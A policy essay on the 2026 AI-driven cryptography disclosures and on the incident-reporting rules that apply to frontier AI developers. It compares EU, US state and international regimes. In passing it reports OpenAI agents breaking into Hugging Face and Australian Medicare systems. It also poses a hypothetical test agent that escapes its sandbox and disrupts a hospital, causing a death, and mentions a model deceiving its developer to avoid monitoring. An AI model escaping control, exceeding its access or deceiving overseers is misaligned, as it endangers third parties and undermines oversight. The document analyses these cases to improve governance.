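The best argument for Anthropic's approach is that an independent check appeared on the same day as the claim. Without it, the public would have read that an AI had broken quantum-proof encryption, and few could have said how large a computer the attack required. The review group welcomed research of this kind "with responsible disclosure of the results". Vinod Vaikuntanathan of MIT, a member of the group, told NPR that companies with the best AI models should be encouraged to try to break cryptography, because only such attempts make people trust it more.

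The group is probably as independent as a panel of this kind can be. Its members take part in a personal capacity. But Anthropic chose which of them saw the drafts, and those members had only two weeks, while two researchers had spent a month on the AES result. The group called its assessment "initial" and said it had used AI models to help estimate the cost of the attack.

Critics object to how little anyone said in the meantime. Ciaran Martin, former head of the UK's NCSC, said the AI companies' silence had made the situation "a clown show". Some experts told CNN that the lack of information had caused undue panic online and in boardrooms, according to The Tech Portal.

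There was nothing to repair before publication, so the embargo was useful only for checking the result. By 27 November Anthropic could have confirmed that it was reviewing a paper on lattices that did not affect RSA. This would have given attackers very little and contradicted the most alarming rumour before it spread. The critics therefore seem right about the last few days, though not about the review itself.

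Anthropic may have had a reason not to give such reassurance. If a company denies every false rumour of a break, people will read its silence as a confession when a rumour is true. A company that expects to find a dangerous break one day might therefore prefer never to comment. But this policy leaves the public without an authoritative answer each time a false rumour spreads, and the company's staff have to follow it too, which Weis's post shows is hard. Anthropic said it had shared drafts with independent cryptographers and the government, which suggests review explains at least part of the delay. It did not respond to NPR's request for comment.

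Google had handled a more dangerous result differently that spring. Its researchers found a way for a quantum computer to break 256-bit elliptic curve cryptography, another common method, with fewer resources. Aaronson's *Quantum computing bombshells that are not April Fools* describes how they published a zero-knowledge proof, which convinces readers that a result exists without revealing the details. Such a proof lets defenders know exactly what threat they face and leaves less room for rumours. It suits a result too dangerous to publish in full. Anthropic intended to publish its papers in full and needed specialists to read them first, so a short public notice would have served it better.

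### Peikert's proposals

Peikert, a University of Michigan professor and chief scientific officer of the Algorand Foundation, a blockchain organisation, wanted companies to disclose much more. In his article of 20 November he asked them to publish the attacks that failed and to give academic cryptographers access to their strongest models, with enough computing time to test encryption properly. Coin Insider quotes his warning that the uncertainty "muddies decisions about which schemes to trust" and could lead people to abandon good ones. He later belonged to the review group, but the group did not say which members had received drafts on 16 November, so it is unclear whether he knew about Anthropic's result when his article appeared.

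A failed attack is useful evidence if readers know how hard the attacker tried. Suppose there is a 10% chance that an encryption scheme has a weakness that current models could find. If a company searches thoroughly enough to have a 60% chance of finding it, and finds nothing, the probability that the weakness exists falls to about 4%. If the search had only a 5% chance of success, the probability falls only to about 9.5%. Readers cannot tell these cases apart if the company reports only that it found nothing.

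When a company says nothing about a scheme, its models may have failed to break it, nobody may have tried, or the models may have succeeded and the company is keeping the result private. If companies routinely published failures, hidden successes would be easier to notice, which is one reason a company might resist publishing. A list of failed attacks could also help an attacker decide where not to look. That seems a minor drawback for well-known schemes, since their designers and users need the same information.

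The request for access is harder to grant safely. If more researchers had strong models, they would find more weaknesses before criminals did and could check companies' claims independently. But a larger group would also make the unilateralist's curse worse. Companies could start with a small number of cryptographers who agree in advance on how to report a break. The Cryptography Incident Review Group endorsed much of what Peikert wanted, urging AI companies to work with cryptographers and to publish what they tried, which systems resisted and how much effort they spent on each.

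### Two official statements on one day

On 2 December the NSA told operators of the government's most sensitive systems to speed up their move to post-quantum cryptography. The agency called the companies' discoveries, together with possible advances in quantum computing, a "significant threat" to systems that protect key information, according to CBS News' *NSA urges agencies to strengthen defenses*.

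The same day, the NSA, the cybersecurity agency CISA and the White House's Office of the National Cyber Director said in a joint statement that AI companies had disclosed discoveries affecting "some cryptographic systems currently in use", but that these did "not present an immediate and widespread threat". Matishak and Martin (2026), in *Feds*, compared the two statements and could not tell whether either referred to Anthropic's published research.

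The two statements can both be true. The NSA was describing the combined danger from AI and quantum computers, while the joint statement covered only the recent discoveries. A threat can also be significant without being immediate. Adversaries already collect encrypted data in the hope of reading it later. Suppose an agency needs five years to replace its encryption, and a message it sends just before the switch must stay secret for another 15. Breaking the old encryption at any time in the next 20 years would then expose that message.

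The audiences also differed. The NSA was addressing people who buy military and intelligence equipment, which they may use for decades and often cannot update. New equipment of this kind must use quantum-resistant methods from 1 January 2027, so the NSA had a reason to issue a reminder in December regardless of what the AI companies had found. MeriTalk's *NSA Urges Immediate Post-Quantum Acceleration for National Security Systems* lists the NSA's instructions, which include inventorying existing encryption and planning to replace hardware. The joint statement was for everyone, including people who had read over the weekend that RSA was broken.

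Amazon, Anthropic, Apple, Google, Microsoft, OpenAI and other companies backed the government's call in a statement late that evening. Zeteo's *Is AI About to Break Encryption?* counts eight signatories. Neither the companies nor the government explained what had prompted the advice. Richard Horne, the head of the UK's NCSC, also urged organisations with sensitive data to speed up, while keeping what The Free Press Journal paraphrased as "a measured approach".

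The phrase "immediate and widespread" would fit both a weakness that might become dangerous in several years and one that already endangers a few systems. A hospital administrator who read the statement could not tell which was meant, or whether the hospital used the affected encryption. According to The Paypers' *ONCD, NSA, and CISA flag SI risks to cryptography* (2026), the agencies gave no technical requirements or timetable, but said they were working to get critical infrastructure providers the information they needed.

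### Which discoveries the agencies meant

On 3 December, *NSA and AI companies say data encryption is at risk* (Brumfiel and McLaughlin, 2026) reported that the cause of the alarm was still unclear. The public record contains several possible causes.

| Possible discovery | Reason to think the agencies meant it | Reason for doubt |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic's lattice attack | Anthropic had shared it with the government | It is harmless at current sizes, and the NSA still recommends the lattice standards |
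| Attacks on structured lattices that build on an OpenAI result | They involve a second company and need no quantum computer | They are only slightly faster than exponential methods, even in theory |
| Two weaknesses that Google DeepMind's AI agents found in 1,024-bit RSA systems | RSA is in wide use | The researchers had already reported them, and experts have advised against keys this short for years |
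| Findings that no company has published | The NSA said that more than one company had made disclosures, and gave no details | No agency or company has confirmed any |

According to Faisal (2026), in *NSA Asked OpenAI and Anthropic to Pause Cryptography Research, NYT Reports*, the Financial Times reported that unpublished breakthroughs at OpenAI and Anthropic had prompted the NSA's warning. This would explain why the agencies were so vague, since naming a weak system before its users can replace it directs attackers to it. But vague wording is normal for the NSA, so it is not strong evidence of a secret break.

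The NSA's technical guidance offers some reassurance about RSA, because the agency suggests 3,072-bit RSA as a possible stopgap for systems that cannot yet move to post-quantum methods. That would be strange advice if the agency believed that someone could now factor numbers of that size. This advice does not rule out a smaller advance that threatens shorter keys. The NSA also tells operators to remove several methods that protect websites, software and cryptocurrencies, but these were never approved for national security systems, and the agency did not say that anyone had broken them.

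### The reported request for a pause

The New York Times reported on 3 December that the NSA had asked OpenAI and Anthropic some weeks earlier to pause their cryptography research and leave any further work to a small team that coordinated closely with the agency. Faisal, who relays the report, notes that neither the agency nor the companies have confirmed or denied it. If the report is accurate, the government wanted fewer people working on these problems while Peikert was asking companies to involve more.

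If fewer people knew of the findings, leaks would be less likely, and theft is a real danger because a company that has found a way to break encryption is an obvious target for foreign spies. But a pause at two companies would not bind their competitors. The attack on HAWK cost about $100,000, which many governments and some criminals could afford once they had a comparable model. If open-weight models trail in cryptography by about as much as they do in hacking, the pause might gain defenders about half a year.

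The request also revives the dispute that divided the Public Cryptography Study Group in the early 1980s. The NSA can use weaknesses in foreign systems, so it could prefer to keep one secret when the people relying on the encryption would want to replace it. The companies could reduce this conflict by agreeing to pause only if NIST and the designers of an affected scheme are also told about any break by a fixed date.

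## What governments require AI developers to disclose

US officials learned of the cryptography findings from AI companies, though no disclosure law seems to have required the companies to report them. Disclosure laws for frontier developers cover the risks of their models and the harm they cause, not what the models discover. The main laws come from the European Union, California, New York and Illinois.

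The EU's AI Act is binding, but gives little detail on how developers of general-purpose models, which can do many kinds of task, should comply. A Code of Practice drafted by independent experts supplies that detail. The Future of Life Institute's *Overview of the Code of Practice* (2025) explains that developers can follow the Code or show compliance with the Act another way. Most large Western developers signed the Code in 2025, but Meta refused, and xAI signed only the chapter on safety and security.

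California was the first American state to regulate frontier developers in this way, with *Senate Bill No. 53* (California Legislature, 2025). New York enacted its Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act in December 2025, then replaced most of the text with a bill that closely follows California's (New York State Senate, 2026). The governor signed the new version on 27 March 2026 (Davis Wright Tremaine, *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers*, 2026). Illinois followed in July with Senate Bill 315, the *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* (Illinois General Assembly).

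### The four sets of rules

In the table, "operations" means the number of calculations used to train a model, and a "large" developer is one with annual revenue above $500 million, including its affiliates' revenue.

| | EU AI Act and Code | California SB 53 | New York RAISE Act | Illinois SB 315 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Who is covered | Developers of general-purpose models with "systemic risk", which the Act presumes above 10^25 operations | Developers of models above 10^26 operations, with extra duties for large ones | As in California | As in California |
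| What they publish | Summaries of their safety framework and model reports, where needed to assess or reduce systemic risk | A report on each new model; large developers add risk assessments and a safety framework | As in California | As in California, plus a redacted audit report from large developers |
| What goes only to an authority | Full model reports, incident reports and, on request, technical documents | Incident reports; large developers' summaries of risks from using models internally | As in California, plus ownership details of large developers | As in New York |
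| Deadline for incident reports | 2, 5, 10 or 15 days, depending on the harm | 15 days, or 24 hours if life is in imminent danger | 72 hours, or 24 hours if life is in imminent danger | As in New York |
| Permitted redactions | Details that would weaken safeguards; sensitive commercial information | Trade secrets; details affecting cybersecurity, public safety or national security; anything other laws protect | As in California | As in California |
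| Maximum penalty | 3% of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher | $1 million per violation | $1 million, then $3 million for each later violation | As in New York |
| Start date | 2 August 2025, with enforcement from 2 August 2026 | 1 January 2026 | 1 January 2027 | 1 January 2027, with frameworks and audits from 1 January 2028 |

Models already on the EU market in August 2025 have until August 2027 to comply. Latham & Watkins' *Illinois Joins Growing State Level Effort to Regulate Frontier AI* (2026) confirms the penalties and start dates for Illinois.

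The EU's computing threshold is a tenth of the American one, so it covers more models. The EU's regulator also receives much more information. Developers that follow the Code must send the EU's AI Office a report on a model's characteristics, risks and safeguards before selling it, according to ALLAI's *GPAI COP Policy Analysis* (2025). CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, judged that the Code's safety chapter goes far beyond current industry practice. But the public may see less than in California, because developers must publish summaries only where this helps to assess or reduce systemic risk.

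None of the state laws specifies how safe a developer's models must be. According to a committee analysis by the California State Assembly, SB 53 "simply requires developers to explain" whether and how they manage catastrophic risks. A large developer can therefore choose modest precautions, but it can be fined for failing to follow the ones it publishes.

When developers redact a published document, all three state laws require them to describe what kind of material is missing and why, and to keep the unredacted version for five years. The explanation helps readers tell whether the developer withheld material for safety or commercial reasons, but it can be vague if a fuller one would reveal the secret. No outsider has to approve the redaction in advance. In Illinois, auditors can see the unredacted documents. State officials can ask for the auditor's report, but the developer may redact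 the state's copy too.

A developer with annual revenue of $20 billion could be fined up to $600 million in the EU, but at most $1 million for a first violation in any of the three states. The states' fines for failing to report an incident apply only to large developers. A smaller company that trains a frontier model must also report incidents, but couldn't be fined under these provisions for failing to do so.

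### One incident under all four sets of rules

Suppose a large American developer has signed the Code and sells its model in the EU and all three states. In February 2027 an AI agent it is testing escapes from the test environment and breaks into the network of a hospital group with sites in Belgium and Illinois. Ambulances have to go elsewhere, and a patient dies. At 9 a.m. on Monday 1 March, the developer's engineers realise their agent was responsible. Some of the hospitals' systems are still down.

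| Latest time | Who must hear | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Tuesday 2 March, 9 a.m. | The police or another suitable public safety authority | The three state laws allow 24 hours if there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury |
| Wednesday 3 March | The EU AI Office and, where applicable, national authorities | The Code allows two days for serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure |
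| Thursday 4 March, 9 a.m. | A new office in New York's Department of Financial Services; Illinois's emergency management agency and attorney general | Both states allow 72 hours after a loss of control that causes a death |
| Tuesday 16 March | California's Office of Emergency Services | California allows 15 days for the same event |

If the hospitals can restore their systems from backups, the disruption may not count as irreversible. The EU deadline would then be Saturday 6 March, because the European Commission's *Code of Practice for GPAI* (2025) allows five days for a serious cybersecurity breach. It allows ten days for a death without such a breach.

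The deadlines also start at slightly different moments. In California, the clock starts when the developer discovers the incident, while in New York and Illinois it starts when the developer has enough facts to reasonably believe that one has occurred. If an engineer had seen suspicious logs on the morning of Friday 26 February, a prosecutor in New York could argue that the report was due on Monday morning. A cautious developer would start counting from the first serious suspicion.

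The first EU report must give the dates, the harm and its victims, the chain of events, the model, the available evidence, the developer's response and any recommendations to the authorities. Developers can leave gaps if they say what they don't yet know, as act legal's *Serious incident reporting under the EU AI Act* points out. They must then send updates at least every four weeks until they have dealt with the incident, and a final report analysing its causes within 60 days after that. The states require only the date, why the event qualifies and "a short and plain statement" of what happened. Developers may correct or expand this later but don't have to.

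At least six offices would therefore hear about the hospital, but none of these rules requires the developer to tell the hospital itself or to warn other companies whose agents might escape in the same way. Other laws, such as those on breaches of personal data, might require the developer to tell the hospital.

California, New York and Illinois all exempt incident reports from public-records requests, so the public would not see them. Each state will publish anonymised annual summaries, and the first are due from January 2027 in California, in 2028 in New York and in 2029 in Illinois. But so few companies train frontier models that an anonymous account of, for example, a hospital death would either identify the developer or be too vague for others to learn much from. State officials are allowed, but not required, to pass the reports to other parts of government.

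### Where the definitions diverge

Small changes to the hospital example change which authorities must hear about it.

| What happens | EU Code | The three state laws |
|---|---|---|
| The agent breaks into the hospitals' network, but nobody is hurt | Report within 5 days | Probably no report, unless the damage is enormous |
| Someone steals the model's weights, but nobody is hurt | Report within 5 days | Probably no report |
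| The model deceives its developer to avoid monitoring, but does no other harm | Probably no report | Report, if this happened outside a test designed to provoke it and shows a materially greater catastrophic risk |
| Conversations with the model seriously damage a user's mental health | Report within 15 days | Probably no report |

The states require developers to report four kinds of "critical safety incidents". Two of these, unauthorised access to weights and loss of control, count only if someone is injured or killed. The Future of Privacy Forum's *California's SB 53* also lists loss of control that causes major property damage, but the law's provisions on reports to the state do not include it. The third kind is harm from a "catastrophic risk", meaning a risk of killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or of causing more than $1 billion in damage, in a single incident. It is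 unclear whether the actual harm has to reach that size. The fourth kind, deception by the model, counts even if it causes no harm.

The EU's definition is broader but also unclear in places. The AI Act's definition of a serious incident doesn't mention cybersecurity breaches, though the Code sets a deadline for reporting them. The Code leaves questions open about the criteria for reporting, according to Latham & Watkins' *EU AI Act*. The Code defines a near miss as a situation in which a serious incident could have happened but did not. Developers must mention patterns of near misses when they report a serious incident, but no deadline applies to a near miss on its own.

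European authorities are therefore more likely to hear about stolen weights, while American state authorities are more likely to hear about a model that deceives its developer. Both events are useful warnings for other developers. A sensible common rule would require developers to report both, even when no one has been hurt.

### Voluntary arrangements in the United States

The US federal government relies on agreements that developers can leave. OpenAI and Anthropic have let its testing centre, CAISI, examine their models since 2024. In May 2026 they renegotiated their agreements, and Google, Microsoft and xAI signed new ones, according to *Google, Microsoft, and xAI agree to let US government test AI models* (Tom's Hardware). Tom's Hardware counts these five as all the major American laboratories, but this omits Meta.

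The agreements give CAISI access to models before release, so it can test their ability to help with cyberattacks or with biological and chemical weapons. These tests give a government better evidence than a developer's own summary does. But CAISI had no permanent basis in law when the companies signed, and bills to give it one had not passed. Developers need not publish the results, so the public has to rely on whatever they choose to release.

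The White House Accord on Super Intelligence adds commitments about how companies supervise themselves. President Trump signed it on 29 September 2026 with leaders of Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI. Mascellino (2026), in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*, describes its four layers:

1. Internal controls monitor what models can do and how they behave, including whether they hack into systems.
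2. An internal team checks that the controls work and that the company fixes any problems.
3. An independent external auditor or evaluator checks the controls too.
4. An independent committee of the board receives reports from all of these people.

On 3 December the companies met administration officials and agreed on dates, according to a White House statement reported by Reuters. By 31 December 2026 they are to form the internal team, hire the auditor and announce a process for putting the controls in place. By 31 January 2027 they are to have minimum internal standards for those controls. They also "will aim" to have the board committee meet by then to review compliance.

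The companies appear to have agreed to announce that process and to publish nothing else. The auditor's findings go to the board committee, and the published terms don't require a company to disclose incidents, test results or failed audits. By contrast, the Illinois law will require large developers to publish a summary of each year's audit and a redacted copy of the full report within 30 days of receiving the report. Under that law, the auditor can't have a financial interest in the developer or charge a fee that depends on the result. A signatory could hire one firm to meet both sets of audit requirements.

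Duball reports in *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments* that the accord has no announced enforcement mechanism and that Trump called it "morally binding". Mark Zuckerberg of Meta described it as a start. Alex Pascal of Harvard's Berkman Klein Center said that only legal liability, regulation and an end to the race between developers would reduce the risks. A board that hears directly from an auditor may catch problems that managers miss, so the accord could still improve safety inside the companies, but outsiders have no way to check whether it does.

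### Two notifications in 2026

The Hugging Face and Medicare breaches show how long it took for information to reach the people affected.

| Hugging Face | Australian Medicare portal |
|---|---|
| 11–13 July: OpenAI's agents attack Hugging Face | 18 June: an OpenAI agent opens non-public files |
| 16 July: Hugging Face discloses the breach | August: OpenAI learns what happened |
| 20 July: OpenAI traces the attack to its agents | 10 September: OpenAI tells Services Australia |
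| 21 July: OpenAI publishes its own notice | 15 September: Services Australia alerts the national cyber security centre |

In the first case, the victim told the public before the developer knew that its agents were involved. The Center for AI Safety's *AISN #78* dates Hugging Face's disclosure to 16 July, and OpenAI's later technical report dates the company's discovery to 20 July. OpenAI published a day later, which would have met any of the deadlines above. A stricter deadline would have made no difference, because the delay came before OpenAI knew. Developers need to monitor their agents closely enough to notice such attacks themselves, but deadlines that start only when they notice give them little extra reason to look.

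In the Medicare case, OpenAI took between 10 and 40 days to tell Services Australia what it knew, depending on when in August it found out. Even 10 days is longer than New York's 72-hour deadline or the EU's five-day deadline. The disclosure would have met California's 15-day deadline only if OpenAI had learned of the intrusion on 26 August or later.

These comparisons are hypothetical, since no injury was reported in either case and the state laws probably did not apply. The EU's rules might have required a report, but to Brussels, not Canberra. The simplest improvement would be to require developers to privately warn the operator of any system their agents have entered without permission.

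Two cases are too few to show how developers usually behave, and people know about them only because someone disclosed them. Lawsuits may reveal more information. Duball reports that a class action in California over the Hugging Face breach alleges that OpenAI violated the state's computer-fraud law. A court could order OpenAI to hand over internal records that no disclosure law covers, though probably much too late to help prevent a similar attack.

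### One national rule or several state rules

Supporters of a single national rule worry about what *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (Levi, Ridgway and colleagues, 2026) calls an "emerging patchwork" of state laws. A developer may have to report the same information to several offices, each with its own form and deadline. Three attorneys general could also interpret the same words differently, and dozens of other states could pass their own versions.

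The three states' laws are fairly similar so far. Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026) finds that they use the same core template, and Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act* says that New York's changes may make it easier to comply in several states. A developer could write one short incident report and send it to all three states within 72 hours. The Illinois audit adds a larger cost, but a company that promised the White House it would hire an auditor has little reason to be surprised by the requirement.

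Federal expertise is a better argument for a national rule than cost. A federal office could compare incident reports with CAISI's tests and classified intelligence, and could judge a claim about nuclear weapons that a state emergency agency might not understand. It could also warn every affected company or agency in the country. A national rule that set only a minimum would keep most of these benefits while letting states experiment with stricter requirements.

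The first argument for state rules is that no federal rule exists. When Governor JB Pritzker signed the Illinois bill, he said that Congress and the president "ought to be passing similar legislation" but had been unwilling, according to the Daily Herald. States can also learn from each other. California gives developers 15 days to report safety incidents, New York shortened the deadline to 72 hours in its own law, and Illinois added audits. If the audits turn out to be expensive and useless, other states can leave them out.

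Critics could object that a few states are setting rules for companies that serve the whole country, and that voters elsewhere have no say. This objection is fair when applied to conflicting safety standards but weaker against disclosure requirements, because people in other states benefit from a developer's published risk assessments without having to change anything.

### The case against compulsory disclosure

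Some opponents think governments should not require disclosure at all, mainly because of its cost, the danger of leaks and the risk that companies will become less candid.

Companies have complained about the cost of the EU's law. In July 2025 a group of European chief executives, including those of ASML and Airbus, urged the European Commission to pause the AI Act for two years, but the Commission refused, according to Transformer's *Who really won the moratorium fight?*. The EU has since postponed the Act's duties for high-risk AI systems, as The National Law Review reported in July 2026, but those duties are separate from the rules compared here. Developers of free, open-source models are exempt from some of the EU's documentation duties unless the model poses systemic risk, according to AKD's *General Purpose AI Code of Practice*.

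In the United States, the $500 million revenue threshold exempts small companies from the most expensive duties, and New York exempts academic research at its universities. The EU has no comparable threshold, but few small firms can afford to train a model using more than 10^25 operations.

The security argument is harder to dismiss. An account of how an agent escaped its controls could help someone make another agent do the same, and each office that receives the account could leak it. If six offices each have a 98% chance of keeping a report private, the chance that all six will is about 89%. The states limit the damage from a leak by asking for only a short statement. The EU asks for longer reports, which are more useful to regulators but also more attractive to spies. It would help if developers filed a brief notice with every office and gave the technical details to only one well-protected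 office.

Compulsory reporting can also make companies more guarded. The state laws exempt incident reports from public-records requests, but the reports can still be used in court. Companies may therefore let lawyers draft each report, or avoid investigating closely enough to form a "reasonable belief" that an incident occurred. Similarly, developers can be fined for breaking promises in their published frameworks, which gives them a reason to promise very little.

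Voluntary disclosure has not been very candid either, and average scores on the Foundation Model Transparency Index fell in 2025. Governments could combine compulsory and protected reports, as the United States does in aviation. US airlines must report accidents, while pilots who report their own unintentional violations to a confidential NASA programme can usually avoid a penalty. AI laws could likewise require companies to report serious harm and protect those that voluntarily report near misses. This would also address the Frontier Model Forum's fear that legal duties will discourage companies from sharing warnings with each other.

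Whistleblower protections matter because most other disclosure duties depend on the company admitting that something went wrong, and employees can reveal what it leaves out. California and Illinois forbid frontier developers from punishing staff who work on incident risks for reporting a serious danger to the authorities, and require large developers to give those staff an anonymous internal reporting channel. New York's act has no such protections, so employees there depend on general whistleblower law. The EU Code includes a commitment not to retaliate.

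### Federal pre-emption

Congress can override (pre-empt) state laws, but as of early December 2026 it had not overridden any of these three. In July 2025 the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove a moratorium on state AI laws from a budget bill. In December 2025 President Trump signed an executive order telling the Justice Department to set up a task force to challenge state AI laws in court, but an executive order can't repeal those laws.

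Congress was still at an impasse after the accord, according to Duball. House Speaker Mike Johnson said that consensus was elusive and that technological change had "rendered obsolete" an earlier House report on AI legislation. Hiscott and Hendrycks (2026) reported in *AI Safety Newsletter* that the November midterm elections favoured candidates who support AI regulation. The election results make Congress less likely to cancel state laws without replacing them, but supporters of regulation could still back replacing them with a strong national law.

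California, New York and Illinois have prepared for a federal law. California's act does not apply where federal law pre-empts it. All three states also let officials accept a federal reporting rule in place of their own if it is at least roughly as strict. New York would still require copies of the reports, and Illinois would accept a federal rule only if it also required independent audits. The White House accord would not qualify in any of the three states because it doesn't require companies to report incidents. The New York and Illinois laws will take effect on 1 January 2027 unless Congress or a court intervenes first.

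## Agreements between governments

The disclosure laws in the EU, California, New York and Illinois bind only developers that do business there. A laboratory elsewhere can post a paper or a set of weights online, and people in all four places can download it within minutes. A developer that dislikes one country's rules can release its work from another that requires less. National laws also do little for people abroad, as the Australian Medicare case showed.

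A country's strict rules on safety training could plausibly spread without an international agreement, but its disclosure rules are less likely to. El Cronista's *UN* reports an argument from a September 2026 conference held alongside the UN General Assembly that frontier models cost too much to train for companies to make a version for each country, so they will build one model to the strictest standard. Safety training becomes part of that model, but a company can still send EU regulators a long report about it and Californian regulators a short one. Companies can also withhold a model from a market. The licence for Meta's Llama 3.2, released in 2024, did not let people or companies based in the EU use the versions that could process images.

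Governments have tried to close these gaps with joint statements, and more countries have signed the vaguer ones. In February 2025 the United States and the United Kingdom refused to sign a summit statement in Paris. The UK cited national security and "global governance", according to the BBC's *UK and US refuse to sign international AI declaration*. A year later the United States joined China, Russia and more than 80 other countries in signing the New Delhi Declaration. MeriTalk's *US Backs New Delhi AI Pact Emphasizing Innovation, Voluntary Safeguards* describes it as non-binding and quotes its emphasis on "industry-led voluntary measures".

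### The Paris Call

On 9 November 2026 President Emmanuel Macron of France brought together about 50 politicians, executives and researchers, in person and by video, to agree on something more specific. The result was the Paris Call for AI Safety and Security. The full text in Government.nl's *Paris Declaration on AI safety and security* (2026) lists nine states and nine companies as signatories:

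- **States:** Bahrain, Canada, Finland, France, Japan, the Netherlands, Norway, Sierra Leone and the United Kingdom
- **Companies:** Anthropic, Black Forest Labs, Cohere, Domyn, Hugging Face, Microsoft, Mistral AI, OpenAI and Synthesia

Press reports differ on the number of signatories. Stanciuc's *AI firms sign Macron's Paris Call* (2026) lists six states and ten companies, including Japan's Sakana AI, while Libnanews' *International security of the AI* (2026) mentions seven companies. The three states missing from Stanciuc's list, Japan, Sierra Leone and the UK, all took part in the meeting, so they may have signed after the first lists went out.

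| Subject | What signatories promise | What they leave open |
|---|---|---|
| Evaluation | To create a common framework for testing frontier models and managing their risks | Which tests to use, and which results should stop a release |
| Publication | To publish "non-sensitive findings" in a standard format and create a shared public repository | Who decides that a finding is sensitive |
| Early warning | To share information and set up warning systems, and to explore whether a new mechanism would help | Who must warn whom, about what and how soon |
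| Shutdown | Developers will build ways to shut down models "within their control", including during training and internal use | When to use them |
| Outside testing | Developers will support qualified independent evaluators "where appropriate and proportionate to the risk" | Who judges what is appropriate |
| Whistleblowers | Governments will offer secure, confidential channels for raising concerns | Which office will run them |

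The shutdown promise is probably the most useful one for developers to keep. A promise that covered only models on sale would not have applied to the agents that broke into Hugging Face. Even the shutdown promise can't cover copies of open weights. Signatories promise only to recognise the danger of people stripping the safeguards from such models, while preserving the benefits of openness.

The wording on early warning is much weaker. Signatories say they are committed to sharing information, but on serious incidents they only "recognize the value" of strengthening existing arrangements. In the earlier example of an agent that disrupts a hospital, the Call would not add a deadline to those already in law or name a new office to receive a report. It could still help if governments used it to agree on how to classify incidents, because one report might then serve several countries.

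The Call has no timetable and no penalties. Companies do commit to strict compliance with safety standards, but only those that national authorities set or recognise, so the commitment adds nothing in a country without such standards.

### The absentees and the critics

Google, Meta, the United States and China did not sign, though the US Treasury Secretary, Scott Bessent, took part in the meeting. Amazon and xAI are not on the list either. Coverage of the Call gives no reason from any of them. Google has signed the EU's Code of Practice, so it does not seem to object to all commitments of this kind. The EU had no official representative among the participants, according to Al Bayan's *ماكرون يدفع نحو تشديد الرقابة على الذكاء الاصطناعي*, an Arabic report on the meeting.

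The American government had objected to a similar French plan a few weeks earlier. France, which chairs the G7 group of rich democracies this year, wanted a high-level group to test advanced models and share information about risks and incidents. According to UA.News' *US rejects France's G7 advanced AI safety initiative*, citing Politico Europe, the French minister Anne Le Hénanff said the United States would not join a statement with the other six members and had asked to wait for its own assessment. An anonymous White House representative called the plan vaguely defined and worried about unnecessary bureaucracy. France intended to raise the plan again in December.

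The complaint about vagueness would apply to the Paris Call too, but the Trump administration has also opposed new international bodies more generally. At the General Assembly, the president rejected any "globalist scheme" to regulate AI. Stan (2026) reports in *The US will ask the G20 not to build anything* that officials planned to press members of the G20, a group of large economies, not to create AI oversight bodies. A more precise French draft might therefore have met the same refusal.

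Stanciuc reports that the French AI safety group CeSIA criticised the Call for lacking enforcement power. In *Sept chakras et zéro contrainte pour l'IA*, a newsletter published before the Call, CeSIA had argued that voluntary principles end up abandoned, bypassed or ignored. The group wants governments to agree on red lines that no AI system may cross, and an international body to verify compliance. Its model is the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), which sets nuclear safety standards and sends inspectors to member states.

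No signatory seems to have replied publicly to CeSIA. One possible defence is that stricter terms would have meant fewer signatures. According to Libnanews, Japan's prime minister, Sanae Takaichi, stressed that states might monitor models in different ways, which would be hard to combine with common red lines. CeSIA is right that nothing in the text would stop a signatory from ignoring it. But anyone will be able to check whether the promised public repository exists and what is in it.

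### What the existing channels carry

The Call's signatories want to build on an existing network of government AI institutes. The network grew out of the *Seoul Statement of Intent toward International Cooperation on AI Safety Science* (2024), which ten countries and the EU endorsed. The institutes launched it that November and later renamed it the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science. Members mainly use it to share testing methods. In the first joint exercise, American, British and Singaporean experts tested Meta's Llama 3.1, and in the second, members tested two open-weight models in ten languages. Such exercises show whether different institutes get the same result from the same test, which they need to know before relying on each other's work.

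Because anyone could download those models, the institutes could compare results without revealing a developer's secrets. Pairs of institutes have done more sensitive work. In late 2024 the American and British institutes jointly tested versions of Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet and OpenAI's o1 before release, and in 2026 they jointly tested Kimi K3. The two governments have shared secrets for decades, so their joint testing doesn't show that a larger group could do the same.

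The Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), a group of mostly rich democracies, runs a scheme for companies to report how they follow the Hiroshima Process, a voluntary code of conduct for AI developers that the G7 adopted in 2023. Companies answer standard questions, including how they identify risks, protect their models and handle incidents, and the OECD publishes the answers. Around 20 organisations had taken part by the spring of 2025, including Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI. They use the scheme to describe their usual practices, not to report that something has gone wrong. TV BUS's opinion piece *¡El G7 no debe acelerar sino asegurar la IA!* complains that G7 ministers had little to report in 2026 beyond a few more company signatures.

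The OECD also distinguishes AI incidents, in which a system causes harm, from hazards, in which it plausibly could. In 2025 it published a common reporting framework with 29 criteria for describing an incident, so that countries could compare their records. The framework is voluntary, and the three American state laws require much less detail. A separate OECD website, the AI Incidents Monitor, is in regular use, but it collects incidents from news reports, so it can't warn anyone about an incident before the press reports it.

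### The US–China channel

The newest of these channels is the only one designed for urgent warnings between rivals. On 25 September 2026, after a summit between President Trump and President Xi Jinping, the White House announced a regular dialogue with China and a "bilateral communication channel" for incidents. China confirmed both the next day. *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) quotes the two announcements, which are almost identical, though the Americans wrote "super intelligence", Trump's preferred name for AI, and the Chinese wrote "AI".

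In November Bessent said that the channel would let either side promptly warn the other about serious incidents. He also expected the two countries to exchange good practices for testing advanced models before release, according to Sputnik's *US, China Launch New AI Dialogue* (2026). On 12 November EconoTimes' *U.S. and China Develop Direct Alert Channel for Superintelligence Incidents* (2026) still described the channel as a proposal under development. No public evidence shows that either government has sent a warning through it, or that the exchange planned for November took place.

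The planned US-China channel for AI incidents may not be ready for use. Paul Triolo, a specialist in Chinese technology policy, said in VOA's *US, China plan AI incident channel* that each government first needs a domestic system that requires major AI companies to report serious incidents. The two governments would then have to agree on how serious an incident must be before they tell each other, and would probably need dedicated technical staff. The US has no such federal reporting law, so a Californian official could know about an incident that the people running the channel had not heard of.

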